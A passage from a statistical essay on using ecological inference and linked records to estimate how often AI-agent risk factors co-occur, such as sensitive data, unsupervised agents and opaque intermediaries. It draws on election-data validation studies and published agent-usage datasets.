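Adding firm size as one more term in the regression would not be enough, because it would raise or lower the whole line by the same amount, but larger firms might supervise sensitive sessions much more closely and other sessions only slightly more. For any fixed set of covariates, the accounting identity makes the relationship between *X* and *T* a straight line, so the analyst only has to work out how the two ends of the line move as the covariates change.

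Choosing the covariates is difficult. Cho grouped the 1,646 respondents to a 1984 California survey into 30 precincts, then used only the precinct figures to estimate the share of Black respondents who were college-educated. Income and age are both sensible covariates for education, but they gave very different estimates.

| Method | Black respondents with college education | White respondents with college education |
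|---|---|---|
| Truth | 53% | 51% |
| King's basic model | 34% | 57% |
| King's model with income | 51% | 54% |
| King's model with age | 17% | 62% |

A researcher who controlled for income would conclude that the two groups were about equally educated, while one who controlled for age would estimate a 45-point gap with a wide margin of error. Cho argues that researchers cannot tell which control is the better choice without the individual answers.

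Adding every available covariate can remove the variation that the method needs. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of the share of each Southern county's population that was enslaved in 1860. It would be a good control for the Wallace vote, since white voters in counties with similar histories may have behaved alike. But it also predicts the Black share of the 1968 population so well that little variation remains for estimation. An analyst of AI use could have the same problem with data-protection law. Sectors under strict rules are mostly the ones with a lot of sensitive data, so comparing only sectors under similar rules leaves few differences in *X*.

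### The doubly robust method

Even with the right covariates, an analyst seldom knows the shape of their effect. Supervision might tighten steadily as firms grow, or change abruptly once a firm is big enough to have a security team. McCartan and Kuriwaki's *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2026) handles this with a more flexible regression, which replaces each covariate with many terms, such as curves and combinations of covariates, and penalises large coefficients so that it doesn't fit random noise.

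The penalty introduces its own error by pulling the estimates towards zero. The method therefore also calculates a weight for each sector. Roughly, a sector gets a positive weight if it has more sensitive data than its covariates would predict, and a negative weight if it has less. With the right weights, the weighted average of *T* across sectors would equal the average *b* without any regression.

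The method combines the two by taking the regression's estimate of *b* and adding the weighted average of the differences between the observed *T* and the *T* that the regression predicts. If the regression is right, these differences average out to zero, even with poor weights. If the weights are right, the added term cancels the regression's error. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because only one of its two parts needs to be right.

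This protects against getting the shape of the covariates' effect wrong, but not against leaving out a covariate. Both parts use the same covariates, so if something like Cho's party leaning is missing, both are wrong. In tests against known answers, the method's estimates were usually closer than those of older methods but were still inaccurate for some groups.

McCartan and Kuriwaki also show that the error from an unmeasured covariate can't exceed the product of four quantities. One is a scale that the analyst can calculate from the data, and another is a correlation that is at most 1. The other two measure how strongly the missing covariate relates to *T* and to *X* after accounting for the known ones. The analyst can't know these two, but can use the same measures for covariates in the data as benchmarks.

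Kuriwaki and McCartan apply this to the Wallace vote. Using their covariates, they estimate that white voters supported Wallace about 10 points less than other voters did, when in fact white voters supported him more. Leaving out just one covariate, the county's state, could shift the estimate by nearly 100 points. An unmeasured covariate far weaker than state could account for the whole 10 points, so a careful analyst would not have relied on the estimate.

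The method can also produce a range for each sector, as King's can, if the analyst makes an extra assumption about how the spread of *b* and *w* relates to *X*. These ranges don't shrink to a point with more data either.

### Why one national figure per factor is not enough

A reader who knows only that 40% of all sessions involve sensitive data and 25% run without approval has data on a single group. That group is one point on Goodman's plot, and a line through one point can have any slope. On King's plot it is one line, and a hill centred anywhere along that line fits equally well. With no other groups to borrow information from, the method cannot narrow the range of 0% to 25%. Any single estimate the software returned would come from its built-in assumptions.

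To get anything more, the analyst needs many groups. King's Ohio example has 131 precincts in one district, and the Pennsylvania one has 250. McCartan and Kuriwaki use 31,853 postal areas to estimate exposure to air pollution by race and income, and their smallest reported simulations have 50 groups. A typical business survey reports results for perhaps only a dozen industries.

The analyst also needs both rates for the same groups. If sensitive data is broken down by industry and agent supervision by country, the breakdowns are no more useful to the method than two national figures.

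The groups must also differ in *X*. Suppose there are 12 sectors, the identifying assumption holds exactly, and the sectors' values of *T* scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5 points. If *X* ranges evenly from 5% to 75%, Goodman's regression estimates the overlap with a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points. If *X* ranges only from 30% to 50%, the analyst must extend the line much further to reach *X* = 1, and the margin grows to about 12 points. The resulting interval is nearly as wide as the 0% to 25% range available without regression.

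Survey error causes a further problem that election data mostly avoid. Cho notes that both Goodman's and King's models treat the group shares as exact, but a survey with 1,000 respondents in 20 sectors has only about 50 in each. If the true values of *X* have a standard deviation of 10 points across sectors, samples of that size add random errors of about 7 points. The errors spread the points sideways and flatten the line by about a third. For a true overlap of 22%, the regression would then give about 18% on average. Adding more sectors with equally small samples would not fix this, because the flattening depends on each sector's sample size.

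To estimate how often a third factor, such as an opaque intermediary, occurs with these two, the analyst could work in stages. The first stage would estimate each sector's share of sessions with both sensitive data and an intermediary. The second would use that estimate as *X* to estimate the rate of unsupervised agents within those sessions. Each stage needs its own identifying assumption, and errors in the first carry over to the second. King describes a similar staged procedure for outcomes with more than two categories and notes that the bounds become less informative at each stage.

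An insurer may be in the best position to use these methods on AI. It could ask several hundred client firms what share of their AI sessions involve sensitive data and what share run without step-by-step approval, even if no firm had counted the overlap. Both shares would probably vary widely across firms, and the insurer would already know each firm's size, industry and claims history. It would still have to assume that, among otherwise similar firms, those with more sensitive data supervise sensitive sessions just as closely as the rest.

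## The third view: count the factors together in the same records

An insurer that surveys its clients can ask each firm to pick some recent sessions at random and note whether each one involved sensitive data, an opaque intermediary and an agent running without step-by-step approval. The insurer can then count how often the three occur together, without assuming anything about how firms supervise their sensitive sessions. People who hold the third view want somebody to collect records like these.

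If the true joint prevalence is 3%, a random sample of 1,000 sessions will contain about 30 with all three factors. The standard error is the square root of 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000, or 0.54 percentage points. The margin of error is about twice that, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 4%. Three separate surveys of 1,000 sessions each use three times as many sessions and narrow the joint prevalence only to between 0% and 25%, before accounting for sampling error.

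A much smaller sample is enough to tell which of the two imaginary workplaces the sessions come from. In 100 random sessions, about 3 would have all three factors if the factors were independent, and about 18 would if they were clustered. An analyst who concludes that the factors are clustered whenever 9 or more sessions have all three would be wrong less than 1% of the time in either workplace.

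Rare combinations require larger samples. If all three factors occur together in 0.1% of sessions, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no such session, and finding none rules out only shares above about 0.3%. Estimating a 0.1% share to within a third of its value takes about 35,000 sessions, compared with about 1,100 for a 3% share.

Starting from the rare factor often takes less work. The bank in the earlier example can draw 200 sessions from its list of money-moving sessions and check the approval setting in each. If 50 ran without approval, the share is 25%, give or take 6 points. The separate rates were consistent with any share from 0% to 100%.

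These margins assume that every session is a separate random draw. If the insurer takes 20 sessions from each of 50 firms, sessions from the same firm will resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. To account for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of sessions per firm and *r* measures the resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical sessions. With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large, and the range for a true rate of 3% widens to about 1.2% to 4.8%.

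### When people don't answer

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people don't answer, and 24 of the 800 who do, or 3%, report all three factors. The share is 2.4% if none of the 200 had all three factors and 22.4% if all of them did. After allowing for sampling error, the range is about 1.5% to 25%, hardly better than the range the three separate surveys seemed to give. But if each of those surveys also had 20% non-response, their range would be 0% to 40%.

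The 20-point gap between 2.4% and 22.4% again equals the share of people who didn't reply, so persuading half of them to reply would cut it to 10 points.

The worst-case range is much narrower when people skip only one question, since a "no" to either of the others proves that a session didn't have all three factors. Suppose the 200 people skip only the question about sensitive data. If 15 of them report both an intermediary and an unsupervised agent, only those 15 sessions are in doubt, and the range is 2.4% to 3.9%. Surveys should keep partial answers, which many analysts throw away.

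An analyst can also assume a limit on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents. If the rate among nonrespondents is between zero and three times the 3% found among respondents, the overall rate is between 2.4% and 4.2%. The analyst needs a basis for that limit, though, because an employee who pasted customer records into an unapproved tool has a good reason not to reply.

Employees can't report some things. They may know that they handled customer records, but not that a reseller passed their prompt along. Somebody has to check the records of the systems involved to find that out.

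### A million tool calls

The largest published set of such records comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other firms' software uses to access its Claude models. A tool call is a single request by the model to do something, such as run code or send a message. Claude then read each call in context and labelled it.

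By these labels, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. These percentages don't show how many irreversible calls had no human involved. About 8,000 calls were irreversible and about 270,000 had no human involved. The 270,000 could include all of the 8,000 or none of them, so the share of irreversible calls without a human could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the two factors were independent, the share would be 27%, or about 2,200 calls.

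Anthropic could replace this range with a count, because the labels belong to the same calls. It could also count the calls with neither a safeguard nor a human, which could make up 0% to 20% of the total.

Anthropic published one comparison of this type. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones, an odds ratio of 3.3. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If irreversible actions are also more common in complex tasks, 27% is too low, but nobody outside the company can check whether they are.

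Sampling error is close to zero with a million calls, but coverage is a bigger problem. If Claude handled a fifth of the world's agent calls and 3% of those had some dangerous combination, the worldwide share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 80.6%, by the same arithmetic as for missing answers. Anthropic also has no reliable way to group API calls into sessions, so a count of single calls would miss an agent that reads a customer file in one call and sends an unapproved email in the next.

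The label "human in the loop" also covers different degrees of supervision. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A table that counted only automatic approval would record experienced users as supervising less. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, argues that a human in the loop "is not a binary safeguard". If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified but has no control over the action. A useful record would note whether somebody could still have stopped it.

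### Why a plot of averages doesn't show the overlap

Anthropic also published what it calls the joint distribution of risk and autonomy. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 on both. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and plotted each cluster at its average scores. Few clusters had high averages on both.

The averages don't show how often single calls score high on both. Here are three invented clusters of 100 calls each.

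| Calls in the cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy | Calls scoring 8 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with risk 9 and autonomy 1, 50 with risk 1 and autonomy 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 with risk 9 and autonomy 9, 50 with risk 1 and autonomy 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 with risk 9 and autonomy 9, 95 with risk 1 and autonomy 2 | 1.4 | 2.35 | 5 |

The first two clusters would appear as the same dot on the plot. The third would be in the safest corner even though it contains five very risky calls that ran on their own.

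The averages do set some limits. One of Anthropic's clusters, in which agents trade cryptocurrency for profit, has an average risk of 2.2, which is 1.2 points above the minimum of 1. A call with a risk score of 8 or more is at least 7 points above the minimum, so at most 1.2/7, or 17%, of the calls can score that high. The average autonomy is 7.7, so many of the trades ran independently, but the average doesn't show whether the riskiest ones did.

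To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so unusual combinations are the most likely to be missing. Many of the riskiest clusters also appear to be security tests, and the company can't tell whether the trades were real. A ten-by-ten table counting calls by both scores would fill the gap left by the averages, but it wouldn't fix these other problems.

### A cross-tabulation of agent tools

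In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents on 19,388 servers. Each server is a small program that gives agents access to one or more tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, such as by editing files or sending email. The model also sorted the servers into narrow ones, which connect to a particular service, and general-purpose ones, which let an agent use a web browser or run any code.

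Stein had download counts for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools made up 64.8% of downloads and general-purpose tools 45.4%. Those two figures are consistent with general-purpose action tools making up anywhere from 10.2% to 45.4% of downloads. The share would be 29.4% if the two traits were independent.

Stein also reports that 94% of general-purpose downloads involved action, which is enough to fill in the table.

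| Share of downloads | General-purpose | Narrow | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 42.7% | 22.1% | 64.8% |
| Perception or reasoning | 2.7% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| All | 45.4% | 54.6% | 100% |

The overlap is close to the top of the range, and multiplying the rates misses almost a third of it. The odds ratio is above 20. Assuming an odds ratio between 1 and 4, as in an earlier example, would have given an overlap of 37% or less. Part of the link holds almost by definition, because a tool that controls a browser or runs code is nearly always taking actions. Risk factors with related definitions will often overlap like this.

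Stein labelled action tool by tool but generality server by server, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. We can check the table's figures, which combine these two levels, against another published figure. Stein found that 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow, so perception accounts for only about 1.6% of the general-purpose downloads. Reasoning tools can add at most 3.3%. That leaves between 40.5% and 43.8% for action, which fits the 42.7% in the table.

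Downloads count installations, though, and a developer may install a tool and never use it. The counts also leave out cached copies and tools that run on remote servers. The study can't cover agent autonomy, because that depends on how somebody has configured the agent. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but Stein's data can't show how many of the payments a person approved.

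### What 98 of 100 products means

The AI Risk Quadrant is a joint count because Neelou and colleagues checked each of 100 agent products for all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta. They found all three in 98 products. The two exceptions were in different product classes, and every product in the other eight classes had all three.

The review's entry rules favoured products that have the trifecta. Adversa AI, the security firm that led the review, says a product needed at least two of four abilities: acting autonomously, using tools, keeping a persistent memory, and breaking a task into steps. Products that act autonomously and use tools often have the trifecta too. The review also excluded chat-only products and products without public security evidence, and it balanced the list across classes. Adding 100 chat-only products with no connections to anything would have lowered the share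 from 98% to 49%. A random sample with 98 out of 100 would put the share among all products between about 93% and 99%, but this sample wasn't random, so that range doesn't apply.

Even a perfect census of products wouldn't show how much people use each one. If the two exceptions handled half of all sessions, products with the trifecta would handle only the other half. Usage can be that uneven. In Stein's data, the top 1% of servers on one download site, 13 in all, accounted for 79% of its downloads.

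A product can also have the trifecta without every session having it. Adversa AI scored each product's default configuration and recorded whether it had each capability, regardless of any protections around it. A customer may have turned one capability off, and many sessions won't touch private data. Neelou told Help Net Security that the version a buyer deploys is often secured differently from the default one.

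So the figure is not a share of agents in use. The security vendor DTEX reads it that way in its post *98% of AI Agents Are Living in the Lethal Trifecta* (2026), which calls the trifecta the default state of "nearly every AI agent already running inside the enterprise". Neelou and colleagues encourage this reading themselves by writing that one hostile document can compromise "almost any agent in production".

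The review's second joint count, which received less attention, sorts the products by whether their attack surface (their exposure to attackers) is large and whether their defences are strong.

| Number of products | Strong defences | Weak defences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large attack surface | 11 | 40 | 51 |
| Small attack surface | 33 | 16 | 49 |
| All | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Multiplying the totals would predict about 29 products with both a large attack surface and weak defences, but there were 40. The scoring rules cause some of the difference. A product gets a lower score for attack surface when strong controls are already in place, so good defences can count twice, which makes the joint count less reliable.

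### Errors in the labels

All three studies relied on AI models for their labels. A few wrong labels matter little for a common factor and a lot for a rare one. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the sessions that have all three factors, but also flags 3% of the sessions that don't. If the true share is 3%, the model reports 0.90 × 3% + 0.03 × 97%, or 5.6%, nearly twice the truth. An analyst who knows both error rates can undo this:

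true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the true share is (0.056 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 3%. Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is small enough for classification errors to matter. If Claude found 90% of irreversible calls but wrongly flagged 0.5% of reversible ones, the true share would be 0.34%, and about three in five flagged calls would be false alarms.

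Errors that affect two labels together are worse, because they can create or hide an overlap. Anthropic found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but that it sometimes reported a human where there was none. So 73% is an upper limit on the share of calls with a human involved. The mistakes came from transcripts that contain a person's words although nobody is steering the agent, such as a user message that the agent is moderating. An agent that answers customers' emails handles such text constantly, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so these mistakes may be more common among irreversible calls. Suppose 4,000 of the 8,000 irreversible calls had no human involved and Claude wrongly reported one in half of those 4,000. A cross-tabulation would then show no human involved in 25% of irreversible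 calls instead of 50%.

In Stein's comparison, the model and human experts agreed on 81% of labels for what a tool does and 72% of labels for whether a server is general-purpose. Stein acknowledges that a single wrong label could move the totals by several points, because 13 servers account for most of the downloads on one site. People can guard against this with little effort by checking the few dozen most popular servers by hand.

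For larger datasets, an analyst can check a random sample by hand and use it to correct the model's total. In the example where the model reports 5.6%, people who recheck 1,000 sessions would find that it overcounts by 2.6 points, give or take 1.1. The corrected share is 3%, with the same 1.1-point margin as a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 used alone, so the million machine labels have not made the estimate more precise. If the model's false-alarm rate were 0.3% instead of 3%, the margin would shrink to about 0.5 points, and the machine labels would be useful.

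Anthropic can't do this on customers' data because its privacy rules prevent staff from reading the calls. It checked Claude's labels against internal data where it could, but the error rates on customers' data may differ.

### Linking records without pooling them

Often no single organisation has all three facts about a session. The employer knows which sessions involved customer records, the gateway operator knows where each prompt went, and the agent's maker knows whether a person approved the agent's steps. None would willingly hand over its logs.

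The organisations can still count the overlap if every session carries the same random code in all three logs. The simplest way is for each organisation to scramble the codes with a shared secret key and send a trusted outsider a list of the scrambled codes for sessions that have its factor. The outsider counts the codes that appear on all three lists and never sees a prompt. However, anyone with both the key and the original codes can identify the sessions.

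Private set intersection removes the need for a shared key. Each organisation scrambles its own list with its own secret key and passes it to the other two, who scramble it again with theirs and shuffle the order. The order in which the keys are applied doesn't affect the result, so a session gets the same final code whichever list it started on. The organisations can then count the codes common to all three lists. If everyone follows the procedure, they learn the size of each list and each overlap but not which sessions are in them.

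Publishing the resulting table could still expose individuals, so many publishers hide small cells, as Anthropic does with small clusters. A cut-off of 50 would hide the count the reader wants, the 30 sessions in 1,000 that have all three factors. Adding a little random noise to every cell is often better. With one standard choice of noise, a published count would differ from the true one by more than 3 only about 5% of the time, so the reader would still see a figure close to 30.

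The hard part is getting the codes into the logs. Anthropic says it can't reliably link API requests into sessions even within its own systems, and it calls for industry-wide research on how to do so while protecting privacy. A customer's software could attach a random code to every request, but an intermediary may remove it, and intermediaries that nobody can inspect are the least likely to cooperate. If a third of the sessions with all three factors lose their codes this way, a true rate of 3% will be measured as 2%. The employer can recover some of these sessions by keeping its own record of the address each request went to.

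## Can the separate figures reveal that an estimate is wrong?

An insurer that can't link its clients' logs may still know how common each of two risk factors is in each sector, and it can use ecological inference to estimate how often they occur together. Defenders of these models think the sector rates are usually enough to show when the estimate is bad, while critics think it can be impossible to tell a bad estimate from a good one using those rates.

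The estimate is badly wrong in this example. Four sectors have equal numbers of sessions. As before, *X* is the share of a sector's sessions that involve sensitive data, and *T* is the share that involve unsupervised agents. *b* is the share of sensitive sessions with unsupervised agents, and *w* is the share of other sessions with them. The insurer knows only *X* and *T*.

| Sector | *X* | *T* | True *b* | True *w* |
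|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14.5% | 10% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 20.5% | 10% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 22.5% | 10% | 35% |
| D | 70% | 20.5% | 10% | 45% |

All four sectors guard sensitive sessions equally well, but the sectors with more sensitive data guard their other sessions less well, perhaps because the people who approve agents' steps spend their time on the sensitive work.

From Goodman's regression, the insurer would conclude that agents run unsupervised in 25.5% of sensitive sessions and 15.5% of the others. The true rates are 10% and about 26%. The estimated joint prevalence is 0.40 × 25.5%, or 10.2%, but the true one is 4%. Both values fall within the Fréchet bounds for the four sectors, 0% to 18.4%, so the bounds don't reveal the error.

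### What the pattern of the figures can show

In the table, *T* rises from sector A to sector C and then falls, so the points lie on a curve, each two percentage points off the line. If *b* and *w* were unrelated to *X*, the points would scatter around a straight line. The curve suggests that at least one of the rates changes with *X*, but it doesn't show which. Each row of the next table reproduces all four values of *T* exactly.

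| *b* from sector A to sector D | *w* from sector A to sector D | Joint prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| falls from 55% to 25% | stays at 10% | 13.5% |
| falls from 32.5% to 17.5% | rises from 12.5% to 27.5% | 8.8% |
| stays at 10% | rises from 15% to 45% | 4.0% |

A straight line wouldn't prove that the estimate is right, either. Suppose the four values of *T* were 16.5%, 18.5%, 20.5% and 22.5%. They lie exactly on the line from before, so the regression again gives 25.5% and 15.5%. But *T* would have the same values if *b* were 7.5%, 11.5%, 15.5% and 19.5% and *w* were 10 points higher than *b* in every sector. Sensitive sessions would then be 10 points less likely to run unsupervised, but the regression would fit perfectly and estimate that they were 10 points more likely to. The values of *T* still lie on a straight line because *b* and *w* rise at the same steady rate.

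McCartan and Kuriwaki have turned the clue from the curve into a formal test of the identifying assumption. They describe the test as approximate, with limited power to detect violations, and recommend relying mainly on sensitivity analysis. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) is more optimistic about regression. It argues that regression can test for aggregation bias if the rates vary randomly between groups. Aggregation bias is the error that arises when people's behaviour varies with the make-up of their group. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a curve can discredit Goodman's assumption but the lack of one can't confirm it.

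### King's comparisons with known answers

The best way to find out how often such failures happen is to test the methods on data where the true answer is known. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supported King's research, announced in *Solution Found to Long-Standing Inconsistencies in Data Analysis* (1997) that King had compared estimates with known behaviour more than 16,000 times.

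The announcement opened with an exam question about a high school where 40% of the children took part in a college preparation programme and 40% went on to college. It asked what fraction of the participants went on to college. NSF called this a trick question that couldn't previously be answered without tracking down the individual students, and presented King's method as the solution. But the fraction could be anything from 0% to 100%, and King's method can't narrow that range with figures from only one school.

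The 16,000 comparisons also amount to fewer than 16,000 independent tests. When Jiang and colleagues assembled their 8,430 datasets, they found only a dozen or so in the earlier literature that could be used to test ecological inference. King's comparisons must therefore come from a small number of datasets, each with many groups. If behaviour varies with *X* in one of them, the errors in the estimates for all its groups are likely to be related.

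According to Cho, the ranges from King's model contained the true values for both groups of people in one chapter of King's own book. In two other chapters, they contained the true values for only one group.

### The dispute with Freedman

David Freedman, who built a rival to Goodman's model in 1991, had already disputed these methods in court. In *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*, Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990) discussed a lawsuit against Los Angeles County that came to trial in 1989, and argued that Goodman's regression relied on very strong assumptions about political behaviour that the data didn't support.

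Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1998), in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, then tested King's method on data with known answers. They reported that its estimates were far from the truth and similar to those of Goodman's regression. Freedman's own neighbourhood model, which assumes that ethnicity makes no difference to how people in the same precinct vote, was the most accurate method in their tests.

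Although crude, the winning rule has the advantage that it never extends a line beyond the data. In the four-sector example it gives a joint prevalence of 8.3%, which is closer to the true 4% than the regression's 10.2% but still about twice the true value. The rule also assumes that sensitive and other sessions in a sector get the same supervision, which is what an insurer would be trying to find out.

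Their more damaging claim was that King's diagnostics, the plots and checks meant to warn an analyst when the assumptions fail, are unreliable. If that is true, a user of King's method can't tell a good estimate from a bad one without already knowing the answer.

King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the critics had misunderstood his approach and their own analyses, and that they had refused requests from him and the journal's editor to share their data and software. McCue (1999), an outsider to the exchange, reports in *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method* that King had to simulate examples to argue that the critics had misapplied the diagnostics, because the critics' data weren't available. According to McCue, the critics answered that King had been the first to refuse to share data, and offered evidence that they had applied the diagnostics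 correctly.

In *Rejoinder to King*, Freedman's group conceded that the method works with some datasets and when its assumptions hold. The group wrote that when the assumptions fail, the estimates and the model's own measures of uncertainty are both unreliable, and the diagnostics don't distinguish these cases from the ones where the method works.

McCue criticised both sides for neglecting the statistics. He pointed out that, apart from the truncation at the edges of King's square, the estimate for each precinct depends only on the model's average rates and the precinct's distance from the regression line. Diagnostics based on those estimates can therefore reveal little more than a plot of the distances would. In the version of the four-sector example where the line fits perfectly, all the distances are zero, even though the regression gives the wrong direction for the link.

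### When the assumption fits

Cho tested King's three assumptions separately. When the groups' outcomes were correlated with one another, or when *b* and *w* did not follow the distribution King assumed, both King's model and Goodman's regression had average errors of about three percentage points or less. Both did much worse when *b* and *w* depended on *X*. Cho tested this with 250 datasets generated by a recipe from King's book, in which both true rates were 50%. On average, King's estimate of *b* was 25 standard errors from the truth, and Goodman's was about 19. If the models' standard errors were right, an estimate would hardly ever be more than three standard errors from the truth. King called this recipe a worst case, because the bounds in the simulated data were nearly uninformative.

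Cho tested the diagnostics more directly on two real datasets. King's basic model had been badly off on the Californian education data, which broke its assumptions. High-income and low-income precincts followed separate patterns, but King's plot showed no sign of two groups. The plot also had a feature listed as reassuring in King's checklist, so a researcher following the checklist would have kept the wrong estimate.

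King's basic model did well on the other dataset, which covered support for Thomas Hsieh, a candidate for San Francisco's city council, among 1,497 people in 37 precincts.

| Method | Support among Chinese voters | Support among other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 88% | 63% |
| Goodman's regression | 91% | 49% |
| King's basic model | 86% | 61% |

The diagnostics were no clearer for the successful estimate than for the failed one. This independently supports what Freedman's group had claimed, although two datasets can't show how common the problem is.

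Cho and Gaines (2004), in *The Limits of Ecological Inference*, explain why no plot can do better. They made up nine districts of 100 voters each and found about 200 trillion ways that individual votes could have produced the same district totals. King's plot has one line per district, and the lines in this example cross near the point where *b* is 70% and *w* is 30%. The plot would look the same if the true averages were both 50%, because it uses only the totals.

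### Race and party in North Carolina

Kuriwaki and McCartan ran the most informative recent tests in 2026. North Carolina publishes each registered voter's race, party and precinct. They totaled these records by precinct and used only the totals to estimate how people of each race had registered. The data covered about 5.1 million voters in 2,465 precincts, far more than any survey of AI use is likely to offer.

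| Share registered as Democrats | Truth | Goodman's regression | King's model | Doubly robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White voters | 19.5% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.6% |
| Black voters | 73.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Hispanic voters | 33.2% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 28.7% |

All the methods overestimated racial polarisation. The true gap between Black and white voters was 54 points, but King's model estimated it at 72, and Goodman's regression and the doubly robust method both estimated it at 67. The doubly robust method controlled for sensible characteristics (education, income, age, population density and distance from a city or university) but barely improved on Goodman's regression in this respect.

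The estimates for Hispanic voters were much worse. King's model gave an estimate 53 points too high, with a standard error of only about one point, and Goodman's regression gave one 25 points too low. Hispanic voters make up 5% of the file, and no precinct is more than 27% Hispanic, so the methods had to extrapolate from there to 100%. AI surveys would have the same problem with a rare factor, such as agents that can move money.

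The next table shows the joint prevalence of race and party, calculated by multiplying these rates by each group's share of all voters. It also shows what an analyst would get by assuming independence.

| Share of all voters | Truth | Independence | Goodman's regression | King's model | Doubly robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Democrats | 14.8% | 6.3% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 16.9% |
| Hispanic Democrats | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

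For Black Democrats, where race and party registration are strongly linked, every ecological method was far more accurate than multiplying the two rates. For Hispanic Democrats, multiplying was the most accurate method, because Hispanic voters register as Democrats about as often as everyone else.

Some of the estimates were impossible, so even an analyst who didn't know the true figures should have been suspicious. Goodman's regression estimated that −1.6% of Black voters were registered Republicans, and the doubly robust method also produced a negative estimate. King's model estimated each party's share separately, and its shares for Hispanic voters add up to 114%. But agent supervision is a yes-or-no factor, so there are no separate shares to add up, and the insurer in the four-sector example would see no impossible figures.

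The errors arise because Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters in mixed ones, and the heavily Black precincts most affect the height of the line at 100%.

A multi-party count model, which courts and consultants also use, had the further weakness that its estimates could change greatly with how the researchers grouped voters. Its estimate for Black Democrats was 83% when they grouped registered Libertarians with unaffiliated voters, but 42% when they treated Libertarians, who are only 0.6% of voters, as a separate category.

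Single precincts are even harder to estimate. Kuriwaki and McCartan cite a 2015 comparison on voter files from five states, in which King's model was off from the true precinct figures by about 15 points on average and Goodman's regression by more than 68. An insurer that used King's model to rank individual clients by their overlap could make errors of this size.

### Two choices on one ballot

The closest parallel to the AI problem is ticket-splitting, which means voting for one party's candidate for president and another party's candidate for the House of Representatives. Each ballot records both choices, but election offices usually publish separate totals for each contest. The task is to estimate how often two particular choices occur on the same ballot, just as the insurer wants to know how often two risk factors occur in the same session.

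Kuriwaki and McCartan obtained anonymous records of whole ballots from the 2020 election in 63 congressional districts. Of the people who voted for Biden or Trump, 5.2% chose the other party's House candidate. The researchers then tried to recover each district's rate from precinct totals.

In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican congressman, Michael Gallagher. The regression line implied 9% for Biden voters and 102% for Trump voters.

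Across the 63 districts, the methods mostly underestimated ticket-splitting, typically by two or three points, which is about half of the average rate. Goodman's regression, with estimates limited to possible values, was off by 3.4 points on average. Controls for income, race, age, population density and the precinct's presidential vote helped modestly. An older method, the Thomsen model, had the lowest average error. It assumes that each voter's two choices reflect correlated underlying preferences. It also underestimated ticket-splitting, and it can't use controls.

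These methods were still far better than multiplying the separate shares. In the full set of records, about 54% of ballots were for Biden and 45% were for Republican House candidates. If the two choices were independent, 24% of ballots would have combined them, but the true share was 3%.

Biden voters split their tickets least in precincts where nearly everybody voted for Biden, and the same was true of Trump voters in Trump precincts. Those precincts again have the most influence on the estimate. Controls can't easily remove this error, because they would have to adjust for the precinct's make-up, and the method relies on differences in make-up between precincts.

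In both tests, the methods exaggerated how strongly the two traits went together, because members of a group behaved most typically where the group was concentrated. AI use might follow this pattern if, for instance, firms that handle mostly sensitive data approve every agent step in sessions involving it, while firms that rarely handle it often forget to. The estimated overlap would then be too low. In the four-sector example the estimate is too high, because only the rate for sessions without sensitive data changes. The political results show that errors of this size are common, but they don't show which way an analyst of AI data should adjust.

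### Small samples and narrow intervals

The four-sector example has so far treated the survey figures as exact. With 100 respondents per sector, each reporting on one session, the standard error of *T* is about four percentage points. The true values of *T* in the four sectors have a standard deviation of three points, so the sampling error is larger than the variation the regression depends on.

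The curve would no longer be a usable clue either, because each data point is only two percentage points off the line. Detecting the curve four times out of five would take nearly 800 respondents in every sector. With 100 respondents per sector, chance would tilt the line downwards in about one survey in eight. The regression would then indicate correctly, but only by accident, that sensitive sessions are less likely to run unsupervised.

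Larger samples make the curve visible but don't improve the estimate. With 100 respondents per sector, the usual 95% interval for the joint prevalence in a typical survey would be about 10.2% plus or minus 4.4 points, which already excludes the true 4%. With 10,000, it would be 10.2% plus or minus 0.4 points. The interval narrows around the wrong value because it reflects only sampling error, not the possibility that the assumption is false.

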